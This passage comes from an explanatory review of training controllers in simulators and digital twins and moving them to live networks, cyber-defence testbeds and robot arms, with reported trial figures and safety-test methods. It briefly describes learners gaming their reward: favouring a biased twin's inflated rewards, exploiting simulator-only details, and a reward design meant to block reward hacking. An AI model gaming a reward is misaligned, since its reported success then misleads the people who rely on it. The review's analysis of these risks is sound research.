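and otherwise there is no deduction. The tilt learner earned 39% more reward than one trained with a standard algorithm on the same noisy data. Because it tolerated errors better, it could also use more twin data, which is where the 28% cut in collection delay came from.

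A simulation of one base station and ten users within a 50-metre radius stood in for the real network. The twin was the same simulation with random errors added, which makes the problem much easier than it would be with a real twin. Random errors tend to cancel over many samples, but a twin that lacks a building will overstate the signal behind that building every time.

The second learner might make such an error worse, because the average reward it tries to raise includes rewards calculated in the twin. If the twin consistently overstated data rates, the learner could increase its average reward by choosing more twin data.

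### Correcting a twin with a few measurements

An operator can also use a small number of real measurements to correct the twin. Ruah and colleagues review three ways to do this. Their examples involve choosing radio beams and sharing a channel, not adjusting tilt, but the methods are general.

To calibrate a ray tracer, the operator places a few test transmitters and receivers in the real network, and a program adjusts the materials in the model until the simulated signals match the measured ones. But if the model has a wall in the wrong place, the program may give it a false material to make up for the error. A better procedure alternates between estimating how far each path's timing is off and adjusting the materials. In a test that used a simulated street canyon in place of a real one, and a model of it with one misplaced wall, this procedure predicted signal power far more accurately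 than ordinary calibration.

Several different twins may fit the same measurements, so a Bayesian method gives each one a probability and trains the policy across many of them, using likelier twins more often. In a simulation of four devices sharing one channel, this produced a better policy than training in the single likeliest twin, and the advantage was greatest when data was scarce.

The remaining method, *prediction-powered inference*, leaves the twin as it is and corrects the training loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce:

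corrected loss = average loss on all the twin data + (average real loss − average twin loss, at the measured places)

Suppose a program that chooses beams has an average loss of 0.20 over 10,000 places in the twin. An engineer measures 100 of those places in the real city and finds an average loss of 0.30, while the twin gives 0.22 for the same 100. The correction is 0.08, so the corrected loss is 0.28. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the twin is. If the twin's errors are fairly consistent, it is also more precise than an estimate from the 100 measurements alone. Ruah and colleagues report that the method can work well when only 1 to 10% of the data is real.

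A single correction can still cause errors, because twins are less accurate in some places than in others. If the twin is accurate in nine places out of ten and understates the loss by 0.8 in the tenth, the average correction is still 0.08, which is too much for the nine and far too little for the tenth. Ruah and colleagues show this problem in a city where buildings block the direct path to some phones. At those phones, a program trained with one overall correction aimed the beam less accurately than a program trained on the few real measurements alone. Separate corrections for blocked and unblocked phones reduced the errors across the city. Here too, the "real" signals came from ray tracing.

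Corrections of this kind would be harder to make for tilt. A base station can quickly try many beams for one phone without disturbing anybody else, but the operator can measure the effect of a new tilt only by changing it for everyone in the cell. Even a few measurements therefore involve some live exploration.

### Trials on live networks

Vendors promote twins mainly as a way to get the benefits of trial and error without the risk. Ericsson recommends training and checking an algorithm in the twin and moving it to the real network only once it performs well enough. The operator Swisscom also had a legal reason to use a twin. Its learner was supposed to help the company meet Switzerland's strict limits on the power that antennas may radiate, and experimenting with power on the live network could have broken those limits.

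Few live trials of antenna control trained in a digital twin have published numerical results. The two clearest are in *AI*, an article by Ericsson, which supplied the technology.

One took place in Málaga, on the Spanish operator MásMóvil's network. Ericsson first trained a tilt controller in a simulator, then let it control 127 cells for five weeks while it continued to learn. Its reward for changing a cell included the effect on nearby cells. It made eight rounds of changes that nobody checked beforehand. Download speeds in busy hours rose by 12%, congestion fell almost to zero, and traffic stayed about the same.

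Ericsson also monitored cells that the controller did not adjust, but the article gives no results for them, so it's unclear how much of the 12% change would have happened anyway. The controller also kept learning on the live network, so the trial doesn't separate the simulator's contribution from that of live experience. Eight rounds are too few to establish safety. Even if none caused harm, the calculation used for cooling plants would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 31% of rounds cause harm.

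The Swisscom trial in Ticino, Switzerland, tested transfer from a twin more directly. The learner ran thousands of rounds in a twin built from the live network's data and chose new power levels for 100 cells. Engineers then applied these levels to the real network without live adjustment. After a further step optimised antenna tilt, transmitted power was 10% lower and download speeds were 12% higher. Lower power can raise speeds because it reduces interference between cells. Another round of both steps brought the total power cut to 20%, but the gain in speed shrank to 5.5%.

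Power was probably easier to model accurately in a twin than tilt. Halving an antenna's power weakens its signal by the same factor everywhere, so engineers can rescale recorded signal strengths, but a new tilt strengthens the signal in some places and weakens it in others. This may be why Ericsson took the power levels straight from the twin but let the Málaga tilt controller continue learning on the network. The published speeds came after changes to both power and tilt, so they don't show how accurate the twin's power predictions were.

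Other live results are less informative about twins. Rakuten Symphony's *AI models in production* (2024) reports that a tilt model had been running in Rakuten Mobile's Japanese network for two years and had raised the data carried per unit of radio spectrum by 25%. The company credits detailed real-time data from the network for part of this success.

The large trials of 2026 tested control of data rates rather than antenna tilt. RF Globalnet (2026) carried an announcement that an Ericsson neural network had raised download speeds by up to 15% on T-Mobile's live 5G network, and Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* reported a test of the same feature in Madrid that July. The neural network predicts radio conditions so that the base station can choose how fast to send data to each phone. Unlike tilt control, this task has plenty of live feedback,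 because the base station detects almost at once whether a transmission got through. Predicting download times for video has a similar advantage.

### Ordinary days and unusual ones

The strongest objection to twins is that they may be inaccurate in conditions their calibration data don't cover. Engineers fit a twin to measurements that come mostly from ordinary days. An event that happens about once a year has about a one in ten chance of falling within five weeks of measurements. *Learn to Augment Network Simulators Towards Digital Network Twins* (2023) found that the gap between a simulator and a real network depends strongly on the network's state, so a small average error is weak evidence that a twin will be accurate during a festival or after a mast fails.

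A twin's radio model should be more reliable in unusual conditions than its models of traffic and movement. Radio waves follow the same physics on the day of a festival or after a mast fails, so a good ray tracer can still calculate the signal. The traffic and movement models describe habits, which people change in an emergency. An engineer can double the number of users in the twin or switch off a mast, which no operator would do to paying customers as an experiment, but the results will depend on a guess about how the crowd behaves.

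Yamany (2026), in *Improving digital twin fidelity for 6G development*, argues for combining live data and field measurements with scenarios written by generative AI, so that twins also cover unpredictable traffic. Yamany is chief technology officer of VIAVI, a company that sells network testing equipment. Generated scenarios would expose a controller to more situations, but they wouldn't show whether the twin responds to them as the real network would. Tao and colleagues suggest comparing the twin with fresh data and updating it whenever the mismatch gets too large. That works better for gradual changes, such as new buildings or growing demand, than for brief ones, such as a crowd that disperses before the update is ready.

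Safe policy improvement handles rare conditions more cautiously because it keeps the old rule wherever there are few records. The old rule may not be good in an emergency either, but the operator at least knows how it behaves. Controllers trained in a twin have no such fallback unless somebody adds one. Lu and colleagues say these controllers need, among other things, live monitoring and a way to return to earlier settings. For tilt, the return has to be quick, because a controller that acts every four or five days, as in Málaga, could leave a bad setting in place throughout a weekend festival.

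## Network defence: from simulator to a digital twin of a company network

An antenna controller gets feedback on every change it makes, even if it has to wait several days. A program that defends a company's computers has to learn from break-ins, which are rare. If a company suffered one serious intrusion a year, a program that needed a thousand examples would take a thousand years to learn. Letting attackers in would speed this up but sacrifice the data and services the program is meant to protect. Defensive actions also do harm, because isolating a server cuts off its users whether or not an attacker has reached it.

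Companies already automate some responses with fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known warning sign appears. Learned responses are still at the research stage. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write that they know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested learned defenders mostly in simulators, and occasionally on small networks of virtual machines.

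### A slow twin and a fast simulator

The *CSLE* platform combines a "digital twin", a realistic copy of a network made of emulated machines, with a simulator, which models the network much more crudely. An attack or a defensive change takes milliseconds in the simulator but can take several minutes in the twin, which is too slow for reinforcement learning.

CSLE first builds the twin from a configuration file that lists the network's machines, software and connections. Each machine becomes a container, an isolated package that runs the same software with the same settings as the original. Imitated links connect the containers. Scripted customers use the services while scripted attackers work through a fixed list of actions. Monitoring programs record the results, including alerts from intrusion-detection software.

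These records are then used to fit the simulator. In a task called flow control, the twin has 31 machines, but the simulator tracks little more than whether an intrusion is under way. Every 30 seconds the defender sees the numbers of serious alerts, milder alerts and login attempts. Kim Hammar of KTH, who developed CSLE, used 21,000 such intervals, about a week of running time, to estimate how often each count occurs with and without an intrusion. The counts in the two cases overlap, so high counts may come from an attack or just from a lot of customers.

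The defender trains in this simulator. At each step it can do nothing or act against suspicious traffic, for example by blocking it. It earns reward while the service runs undisturbed and loses reward while an intrusion continues. The trained policy then runs in the twin, where it receives real alerts from the detection software and its decisions become real commands. If it does well there, the operator finally deploys it on the company's network. Otherwise the operator collects more data from the twin, refits the simulator and trains the policy again.

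An earlier platform, CyGIL, also generated its simulator from records of an emulated network, but its developers found it hard to know how many records were enough. According to *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), the first version needed as much data as it took to train one complete agent in the emulated network, so the simulator saved time only on later agents. The developers later combined training in the two environments.

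### Four tasks and a small gap

Hammar tested the cycle on four tasks for the defender: flow control, moving machines between zones of a 64-machine network, deciding when to restore web-service copies that an attacker might control, and deciding how many copies to run. The attacker followed a fixed strategy in some versions of these tasks and adapted in others, which made six learning problems in all.

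The learned policies did slightly worse in the twin than in the simulator. *CSLE* shows the gap in graphs, where the two curves lie close together, but doesn't quantify it. The learned policies did much better than two fixed rules, one that blocked traffic when the estimated probability of an intrusion passed 75% and one that restored a component after any alert of at least medium priority.

The small gap shows that a very simple simulator kept most of what mattered in the twin. It is not evidence that the twin resembles a working company network, because the same twin supplied the training data and served as the test. If real customers cause more false alarms than the scripted ones, the training data and the test will contain the same error, and the two curves will still match. Hammar did not try the policies on a production network, for safety and operational reasons, and says further study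 is needed to find out whether they would perform as well there.

### A parameter set wrongly

Hammar also tested how errors in the simulator affect the policies trained in it. In the flow-control twin, an intrusion had a 1% chance of starting in each interval. Hammar trained policies in simulators set to other values, then ran them in the unchanged twin. Small errors noticeably changed the performance predicted by the simulator, but only slightly changed the policies' actual performance in the twin.

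A simplified defender shows how this can happen. At each interval it updates b, its estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way. Let p be the chance that an intrusion begins, and let k be how many times likelier the latest alerts are during an intrusion than in normal operation. Then

q = b + p(1 − b)

b′ = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

The first line allows for a new intrusion, and the second takes the alerts into account. Suppose b starts at 0, an attack begins, k is 10 at every interval, and the defender blocks traffic once b passes 75%.

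| Assumed p | b after one interval | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 9% | 53% | 92% |
| 5% (wrong) | 34% | 86% | 98% |

If the chance of an intrusion beginning in each interval is set to 5% in the simulator, instead of the correct 1%, the defender acts after two intervals instead of three, which is 30 seconds earlier. The predicted score changes far more. The simulated network runs for an average of 20 intervals before an intrusion begins, instead of 100, so the simulator predicts about a fifth as much reward for undisturbed service, before discounting.

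The wrong value changes the predicted score directly, but it affects the score in the twin only if it changes what the policy does. An operator could therefore have a good policy and a bad forecast of how well it will work. This is reassuring about the policy, though the test covered only one parameter in one task. The simplified defender would be much more sensitive to an error in k, which depends on how attackers and customers behave.

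### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Most research on automated defence uses a simulator with no twin to check it against. The best-known simulator is CybORG, from Australia's defence science agency. Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) did plan for such a check in *CybORG* by defining every action twice, once as a change to the simulator's state and once as a real command for a network of virtual machines.

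In their first test they trained 21 agents in the simulator and ran each one ten times on the virtual machines. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs (66%). Almost half the agents succeeded every time, and four never did. One failure probably occurred because the agent relied on a detail found only in the simulator's observations. The agents were attackers in a scenario with only three machines and no defender, so the 66% figure doesn't measure how well defence transfers. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) nevertheless cites it as evidence of the gap that automated defence has to overcome.

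CybORG became the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions run by a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Entrants submit a defender, and the organisers score it inside the simulator. Researchers have used the second challenge most. It has 13 machines, and the defender sees four bits of information about each. The emulator was closed source, as *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) notes, so outside researchers could not use it to check their results. *CybORG++* (2024) later found bugs in the simulator, including several defensive actions that did not work as intended. These bugs had probably influenced the strategies defenders learned.

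The fourth challenge is more realistic, with several defenders who each see part of a larger network. Rice and colleagues audited its scoring and found a fault in how it handles Restore, an action that returns a machine to a clean state. If a defender orders a Restore while still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discards the order without an error message but still deducts a point. The two best-known entries, KEEP and H-MARL, avoid this by checking whether a defender is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, the average loss more than doubled, even though the actions carried out in the simulated network stayed exactly the same.

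Small differences in score mean little. Two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 scenarios could differ by up to 14.9 points because the policy makes some of its choices at random. The top two entries in the competition were only 4.65 points apart.

CSLE gives its defender only what detection software reports, which avoids a common weakness of these simulators. A simulator can tell the defender which machines an attacker controls, but real networks don't provide this information. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists, who repeatedly warned against such "magic" observations.

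### What failed on virtual machines

The most informative recent test of transfer is *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). It trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them on 37 virtual machines in a Swedish cyber range, a network for security exercises. In each of 134 two-hour episodes, an automated attacker moved through the network. In some episodes, simulated staff also sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines.

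The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. At every step, it received a penalty for each machine the attacker controlled and another for each machine the defender had shut down or cut off. One policy was trained on perfect alerts, and another on alerts with a 1% rate of false alarms and a 1% rate of missed attacks. The table gives average total penalties, so lower is better.

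| Defender | Focused attacker, no staff | Focused attacker, with staff | Wide-ranging attacker, no staff | Wide-ranging attacker, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned from perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned with errors in the alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
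| Human operators | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

The simulator was wrong mainly about false alarms. With staff present, each warning sign had an average 3.3% chance of appearing falsely at any 30-second step, or about eight times in two hours. The policy trained on perfect alerts had learned that an alert means an attack. Against the focused attacker with staff present, its defensive actions alone incurred a penalty of 11,770, about the same as for switching off ten workstations for the whole two hours, compared with 815 for the human operators' actions.

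Training with errors made the policy wait more often, at 94% of steps compared with 85% for the other learned policy. It had the lowest average cost of the automated defenders that took any action, but doing nothing was still better against the focused attacker. That result depends on the costs assigned in the scenario, and the organisation that designed it valued availability highly. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that the attacks would have to cost about 30% more before any of the automated defenders was worth using against that attacker. The comparison with people is weaker evidence because only five took part.

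Other mismatches came from ordinary faults. In the simulator, every command worked, but on the range some commands failed because a message queue was full. One warning sign never reached the defender. The machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, so nobody could remove the attacker completely, although this was possible in the simulator. In an early version, cutting off a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender could not see what happened there next.

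The attacker also had faults. For several rounds it barely worked, and the researchers credited the defenders for the lack of damage. They noticed the problem only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. A team that tests learned policies only against one another could easily miss such a fault.

Du and Kiekintveld train their defender directly in the emulated network, so it doesn't have to move from a simulator to virtual machines. The defender learns a model of the network as it goes and does most of its practice inside that model. Eight copies of an eight-machine network ran in parallel for three days, which allowed at most about 4,100 eight-minute episodes. The defender's average loss against a cautious attacker was 48, compared with 138 for a set of expert rules, and against a bolder attacker it was 38, compared with 88 for the rules.

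Du and Kiekintveld's test environment still differs from a real company network. They call it an "operational network" but make clear that it has no real attackers or users. The defender also learns to predict what the attacker did and which machine it will choose next, using a record of both that the environment provides during training but a company under attack would not have.

Britain's defence laboratory has gone a little further, moving an agent trained in its PrimAITE simulator to a system that includes physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues report some success after a lot of engineering work. Defenders built on language models may not need a simulator for training, but Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) write in *ARENA* that such agents often do worse when the same attack takes place on a different platform or with different monitoring tools.

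### Simulated staff and attackers

Simulated staff can affect results even when they aren't very lifelike. Those on the Swedish range followed fixed schedules, but when the attacker was focused, their presence roughly doubled the costs of both the fixed rule and the policy trained on perfect alerts. Real staff are less predictable. The simulated staff also behaved unpredictably for a short time, when they could switch machines on and kept restarting those the defender had shut down. The researchers removed that ability, although a real person whose computer had just gone off would probably restart it too.

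CSLE's customers are even simpler, typically arriving at random at a set rate, staying for a random time and moving between services with fixed probabilities. A real company has rush hours, software updates that reach every machine on the same night, and people who forget their passwords over a holiday. All of these can cause bursts of alerts unrelated to any attack.

A company could check this half of the model safely by recording alerts on its own network for a few ordinary weeks, without letting the defender act, and comparing them with the twin's. Some of those weeks might contain an unnoticed intrusion, but the comparison would still reveal large errors in the false-alarm rate. The other half, the alerts during an attack, has no equivalent check because past incidents are few and future attackers may use different methods.

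Rice and colleagues' audit shows how much a defender's results can depend on the attacker. They kept the simulated network and the two best-known defenders from the fourth CAGE challenge but changed the scripted attacker's priorities, so that it took control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. Both defenders' losses rose about sixfold. Part of that rise reflects the attacker rather than the defenders' failure to adapt, because a more destructive attacker would increase any defender's losses. Separating the two effects would require training a defender against the new attacker and measuring how much of the loss it avoided.

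### Attackers who adapt

Unlike the air in a data centre, an attacker may change its behaviour to defeat the controller. A simulator fitted to records of attacks describes how attackers behaved against the old defence. A new defence gives attackers a reason to behave differently, so deploying the policy can itself make the simulator wrong. The simulation lemma's guarantee applies here only if the attacker follows the same strategy in the model and in reality.

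Three of CSLE's six learning problems allow for this by treating defence as a game. In two of them, the defender and the attacker take turns training, each learning the best reply to the other's past behaviour. If training reaches an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing strategy alone. Because the defender gains as the attacker loses, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the defender a minimum result against every attacker the model allows, which is a much stronger assurance than a good score against one scripted attacker.

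The guarantee depends on which attacks the model includes. In the flow-control game, the attacker knows everything the defender sees and does, but it can choose only when to start and end the intrusion. It can't choose a stealthier method that triggers fewer alerts, because the model draws the alerts during an intrusion from one fixed distribution.

A quieter attacker lowers the simplified defender's k. If the alerts look equally likely with or without an intrusion, k is 1, and the defender's estimate rises only because time is passing. It then passes 75% after 138 intervals, or 69 minutes, instead of a minute and a half. If the attacker keeps k at 0.9, by causing slightly fewer alerts than expected in a normal half-minute, the estimate never gets above about 9% and the defender never acts.

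Hicks and colleagues recommend training against varied attackers, including ones that learn alongside the defender. That should produce less brittle policies, but the attackers will still use only the actions that somebody has programmed. Du and Kiekintveld do not study adaptive attackers. CSLE's cycle can add a new kind of attack to the twin, measure the alerts it triggers and train again, but somebody has to discover the attack first, and the current defender may not have raised an alarm.

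## Robots: training in a twin, then practising on the real machine

Researchers rarely let a learned network defender act on a working company's network, but they can finish a robot's training on the real robot. A laboratory arm is slow and bolted to a table, and a person can stand beside it and take over the controls.

How much real practice a robot needs depends on the task. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomised physics, now routinely work on legged robots without further training. Handling objects usually requires some real data because simulators approximate contact and deformation poorly. Two systems from 2026 train a robot arm in a digital twin, then let it practise on a real table for less than half an hour per task.

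### How TwinRL widens the range of situations

In *TwinRL-VLA*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into small movements of a robot arm. The four tasks were putting a banana on a plate, inserting a hexagonal block, inserting a three-column block and wiping a whiteboard.

Such a model starts by imitating demonstrations, which a person gives by steering the arm. In a block-insertion test, a policy trained on 30 demonstrations from one part of the table never succeeded in another part. When the robot practised there without human help, it still wasn't earning reward consistently after about two hours, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. With a person correcting it, the robot passed 90% success in the familiar part within about 45 minutes, but learned much more slowly in the new part.

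TwinRL uses a twin to supply the missing demonstrations. Someone films the table with a phone for about a minute, and software turns the video into a three-dimensional scene in about ten minutes. The software then works out how the gripper would have to move if the object started somewhere else, and renders what the cameras would see. The twin reproduces geometry and appearance but doesn't simulate forces. It would fail the strict test for a digital twin because it is built once from a video and isn't kept up to date.

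The full method adds 90 twin demonstrations to the 30 real ones. Of those 90, 60 are in the familiar part of the table and 30 are in the new part. The policy then practises in many copies of the twin at once, and recordings of this practice go into the store of experience the real robot will learn from. Once practice moves to the real arm, the policy is still tested in the twin from many starting positions. The arm practises mostly from those where the policy often fails, while a person corrects it.

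Xu and colleagues report success rates close to 100% in both parts of the table, after an average of about 20 minutes of real practice per task. Two earlier methods without a twin took about 30 minutes and averaged 71% and 77%.

### A better start and better-aimed practice

A twin can give the robot a better starting policy, and it can also find out where real practice would be most useful. Tests on the hexagonal block separate these benefits. The starting policies, before any real practice, did better with more twin demonstrations:

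| Twin demonstrations (familiar part / new part) | Success in familiar part | Success in new part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 30 / 30 | 70% | 30% |
| 60 / 30 | 80% | 40% |
| 30 / 60 | 70% | 70% |

Xu and colleagues tested whether using the twin to choose the robot's starting positions improved training. They compared training with and without this step, keeping the initial policy and stored recordings the same. The robot reached a 100% success rate after about 14 minutes when the twin was used this way, but learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate when it was not.

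The twin's choices are only useful if it finds the positions that are hard in reality. Xu and colleagues divided the table into 12 areas and ran the same policy five times in each, on the real arm and in the twin. The same area was worst in both, with one success in five tries. The results agreed less elsewhere. The real arm failed once in each of two other areas, and the twin picked out one of these, along with four areas where the real arm had not failed. Five tries are too few to rank areas this similar, since a policy that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed in all five about a third of the time. The test is decent evidence that the twin can find a very bad spot, but weak evidence about finer differences.

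Failed runs from the twin slowed learning on the real robot. Putting 20 successful twin runs in the store cut the real practice needed from 5,000 steps to 3,500. When the store also held 40 failed runs, practice took 7,000 steps and success reached only 70%. Xu and colleagues think the twin's failures were mostly random and unlike those on the real table. That is plausible because the twin did not simulate forces, whereas real failures involved contact, such as fingers knocking the banana aside or blocks catching on the edge of the board.

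### TwinBridge carries over the reward as well

A robot that gets a reward only when it finishes a task learns slowly if it rarely finishes. *TwinBridge* describes a way to reward partial progress on five laboratory tasks. Its digital twin simulates physics, so it can track whether the gripper is holding a tube, whether the tube is lined up and how far it has been inserted.

Each task has an ordered list of events. To load a tube into a centrifuge, for example, the robot must grasp it, lift it clear of the rack, line it up and insert it. The robot gets credit for each event once, and only after the earlier ones. Between events, it gets credit only for progress beyond its previous best. Pulling the tube out and pushing it back to the same depth therefore earns no credit, which prevents one easy form of reward hacking.

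A real robot can't read these facts from a simulator, so a second neural network estimates them from camera images. It learns from simulated images, which the simulator labels automatically, and from a few real recordings that people labelled. The network then stays fixed while the robot practises. On 50 real recordings kept out of its training, it scored 99.3% on a measure that combines missed events and false detections. But all 50 showed successful attempts, so the test is weak evidence of whether the network would mistake a failure for a success.

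The table gives success rates over the last ten practice episodes for each task. All four methods allowed a person to correct the robot, and with the last method the robot learned by imitating the corrections.

| Task | Policy and reward model from the twin | Reward model only | Neither | Imitating corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a tube | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Removing a lid | 100% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
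| Loading a tube | 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Attaching a pipette tip | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Pipetting | 100% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Average | 98% | 92% | 44% | 76% |

Most of the improvement in final success came from the reward model, while starting with a policy from simulation mainly saved time. With that start, the robot reached 80% success at picking up a tube after 3.9 minutes instead of 9.2, and at removing a lid after 7.6 minutes instead of 12.9. It was also faster on the other three tasks. No task took more than 25 minutes of real practice.

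An operator attended the robot during those minutes and could override it at any time. The operator's share of the work fell as the policy improved, reaching zero in the last ten episodes of every task. *TwinBridge* plots this share without giving totals, so it is hard to say how much human labour the twin saved. The 25 minutes also exclude the work of building the twin, demonstrating the tasks in simulation and labelling the real recordings.

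### How much ten trials can tell

For ten successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 69% to 100%. For nine in ten, it is about 55% to almost 100%. The difference between 90% for loading a tube and 100% for pipetting may therefore be due to chance.

Across the five TwinBridge tasks combined, the full method succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes, a range of 89% to almost 100%. Without the simulated start it succeeded in 46 of 50, a range of 81% to 98%. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap between 46 successes with the reward model and 22 without it. These ranges treat the episodes as independent, but all ten episodes for each task come from one stretch of training, and another stretch might have gone better or worse.

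TwinRL's results rest on at least ten trials per part of the table for each task, so the ranges are similarly wide. Reporting how long a robot took to reach 100% success can also mislead, because a policy with a true success rate of 80% has an 11% chance of a perfect score in ten trials. If it is tested five times during training, the chance of at least one perfect score is 43%.

### What a short real phase can repair

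Practice on the real machine can correct an error that happens often and that either the reward reflects or the person notices. At the speed of TwinRL's arm, a robot can make roughly 200 attempts in 20 minutes. If the twin's friction error spoils one attempt in ten, the robot will encounter the problem about 20 times and can learn to push the block differently.

A fault that breaks something once in 1,000 attempts has an 82% chance of never occurring in those 200. The robot then has no example of the fault to learn from, and its record looks perfect. A careful operator, who rightly steps in before the gripper crushes a tube, makes such gaps more likely because the recordings then contain the rescue and not the accident.

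*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example of learning from records without accidents. The researchers built simulators of a walking robot from 10,000 rows of recorded data that contained no falls. The simulators predicted new recordings accurately. But when policies trained in them were tested with full physics, the robot fell in all 80 episodes, compared with at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators. Because their data contained no falls, the simulators almost never predicted one, and training produced movements that worked only in the simulators.

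Practice also can't correct harmful behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot may still place objects accurately after transfer while pressing harder than its force limit allows. If the reward measures only placement, more practice doesn't train the robot to press more gently. The robot needs a force sensor and a limit separate from the reward, much like the temperature limits in a cooling plant.

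Conditions can also change after practice ends. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) reports trials of a simulator-trained policy with the table 6 millimetres higher than expected. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. A gripper with some give raised lifts to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7% without any change to the training, which suggests that softer hardware can reduce the harm from errors nobody foresaw.

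Practising on the real machine is riskier when the machine is faster. In *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a full-size driverless race car trained in simulation and then kept learning on a track. Early runs could fail when the car had too little real data, and it could still go outside its safety limits while adapting.

### Proving that a new policy is safe

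A few dozen trials can't establish that a robot is safe, so some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) offers one that applies before any practice on the real robot. Its method trains a policy across many randomised simulators and penalises it for entering situations where their predictions differ. The proof assumes a limit on the worst-case gap between the simulators and reality, which is difficult to check without extensive real data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves safety during learning. Its method uses existing policies to keep the learner safe and guide its exploration, and the paper reports tests in simulation and on real hardware.

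Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, prove a safety guarantee that holds however inaccurate the simulator is. Their method, Dejavu, requires a safe policy that already runs on the real system. It uses a simulator to produce a possible replacement, which must pass a test on recordings of the old policy before it can control the real system. The replacement counts as safe if its expected total cost, with later costs discounted, does not exceed a chosen limit.

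The test reweights the recordings to estimate how well the new policy would have performed, as in off-policy evaluation of antenna tilt. But a robot takes many steps, and the weights for each step are multiplied together. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, the weight reaches 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few recordings would then dominate the estimate, so in practice the new policy has to stay close to the old one.

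Dejavu then places a series of bets that the new policy is safe. Let Y be the reweighted cost of one recorded run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the limit on the same scale. The test starts with a capital of 1, and after each run

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y))

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before looking at that run. Cheap runs increase the capital and expensive ones reduce it. If the policy's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets don't favour the test, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the operator can check after every run and approve the policy as soon as the capital reaches 20.

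Repeated tests would eventually let an unsafe policy through if each had a 5% chance of error. Dejavu therefore divides one overall error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, however long the series gets. When a policy passes, its test's share carries over to later tests. The result is that

chance that any policy ever deployed is unsafe ≤ error budget + chance that the first policy was unsafe

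In the experiments these were 7.5% and 2.5%, so the total was at most 10%.

The proof assumes that each step's cost has a known maximum, that the multiplied weights stay below a known cap, that the runs are independent, and that the real system does not change, which rules out a gripper that wears down. Recordings of the current policy that are used to test a replacement must not also be used to train or choose it. A bad simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it tends to produce policies that need more recordings to pass, or that never pass.

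The main weakness is the amount of data needed, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge. Suppose that each run does either no harm or the maximum harm, and the limit is one harmful run in 1,000. Even if the new policy is almost identical to the old one, approval at the 5% level takes about 6,000 runs without harm. That is twice what the rule of thumb for cooling plants requires, because Dejavu caps each bet at half the largest possible stake. Raising the cap on the weights from 1 to 10 increases the number of runs to about 60,000.

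Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks. They trained it in a deliberately optimistic simulator and used a second simulation in place of the real environment. Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than SPiDR or an older testing method. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit. On two of the tasks, Dejavu could take up to 10 million "real" steps. TwinBridge's robot, which takes ten steps a second, would need more than 11 days of continuous operation to take that many.

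The guarantee also covers only the average harm, as scored by the operator. If a scratched tube and a broken arm both score 1, a policy that scratches fewer tubes can pass the test even if it breaks more arms.

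## Assistants that keep learning from their users

The safety guarantees for robots hold only if the real system stays the same and the operator can score every harm. Neither condition is met when an assistant learns from its users, because its live environment is people, who adjust to each new version. Its reward usually comes from their reactions, which don't always show whether it helped them.

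### Learning when to suggest code

Cursor's programming editor has an autocomplete feature called Tab. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next edit and may display it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains the model on the suggestions that people accept and reject.

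Wrong suggestions interrupt people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

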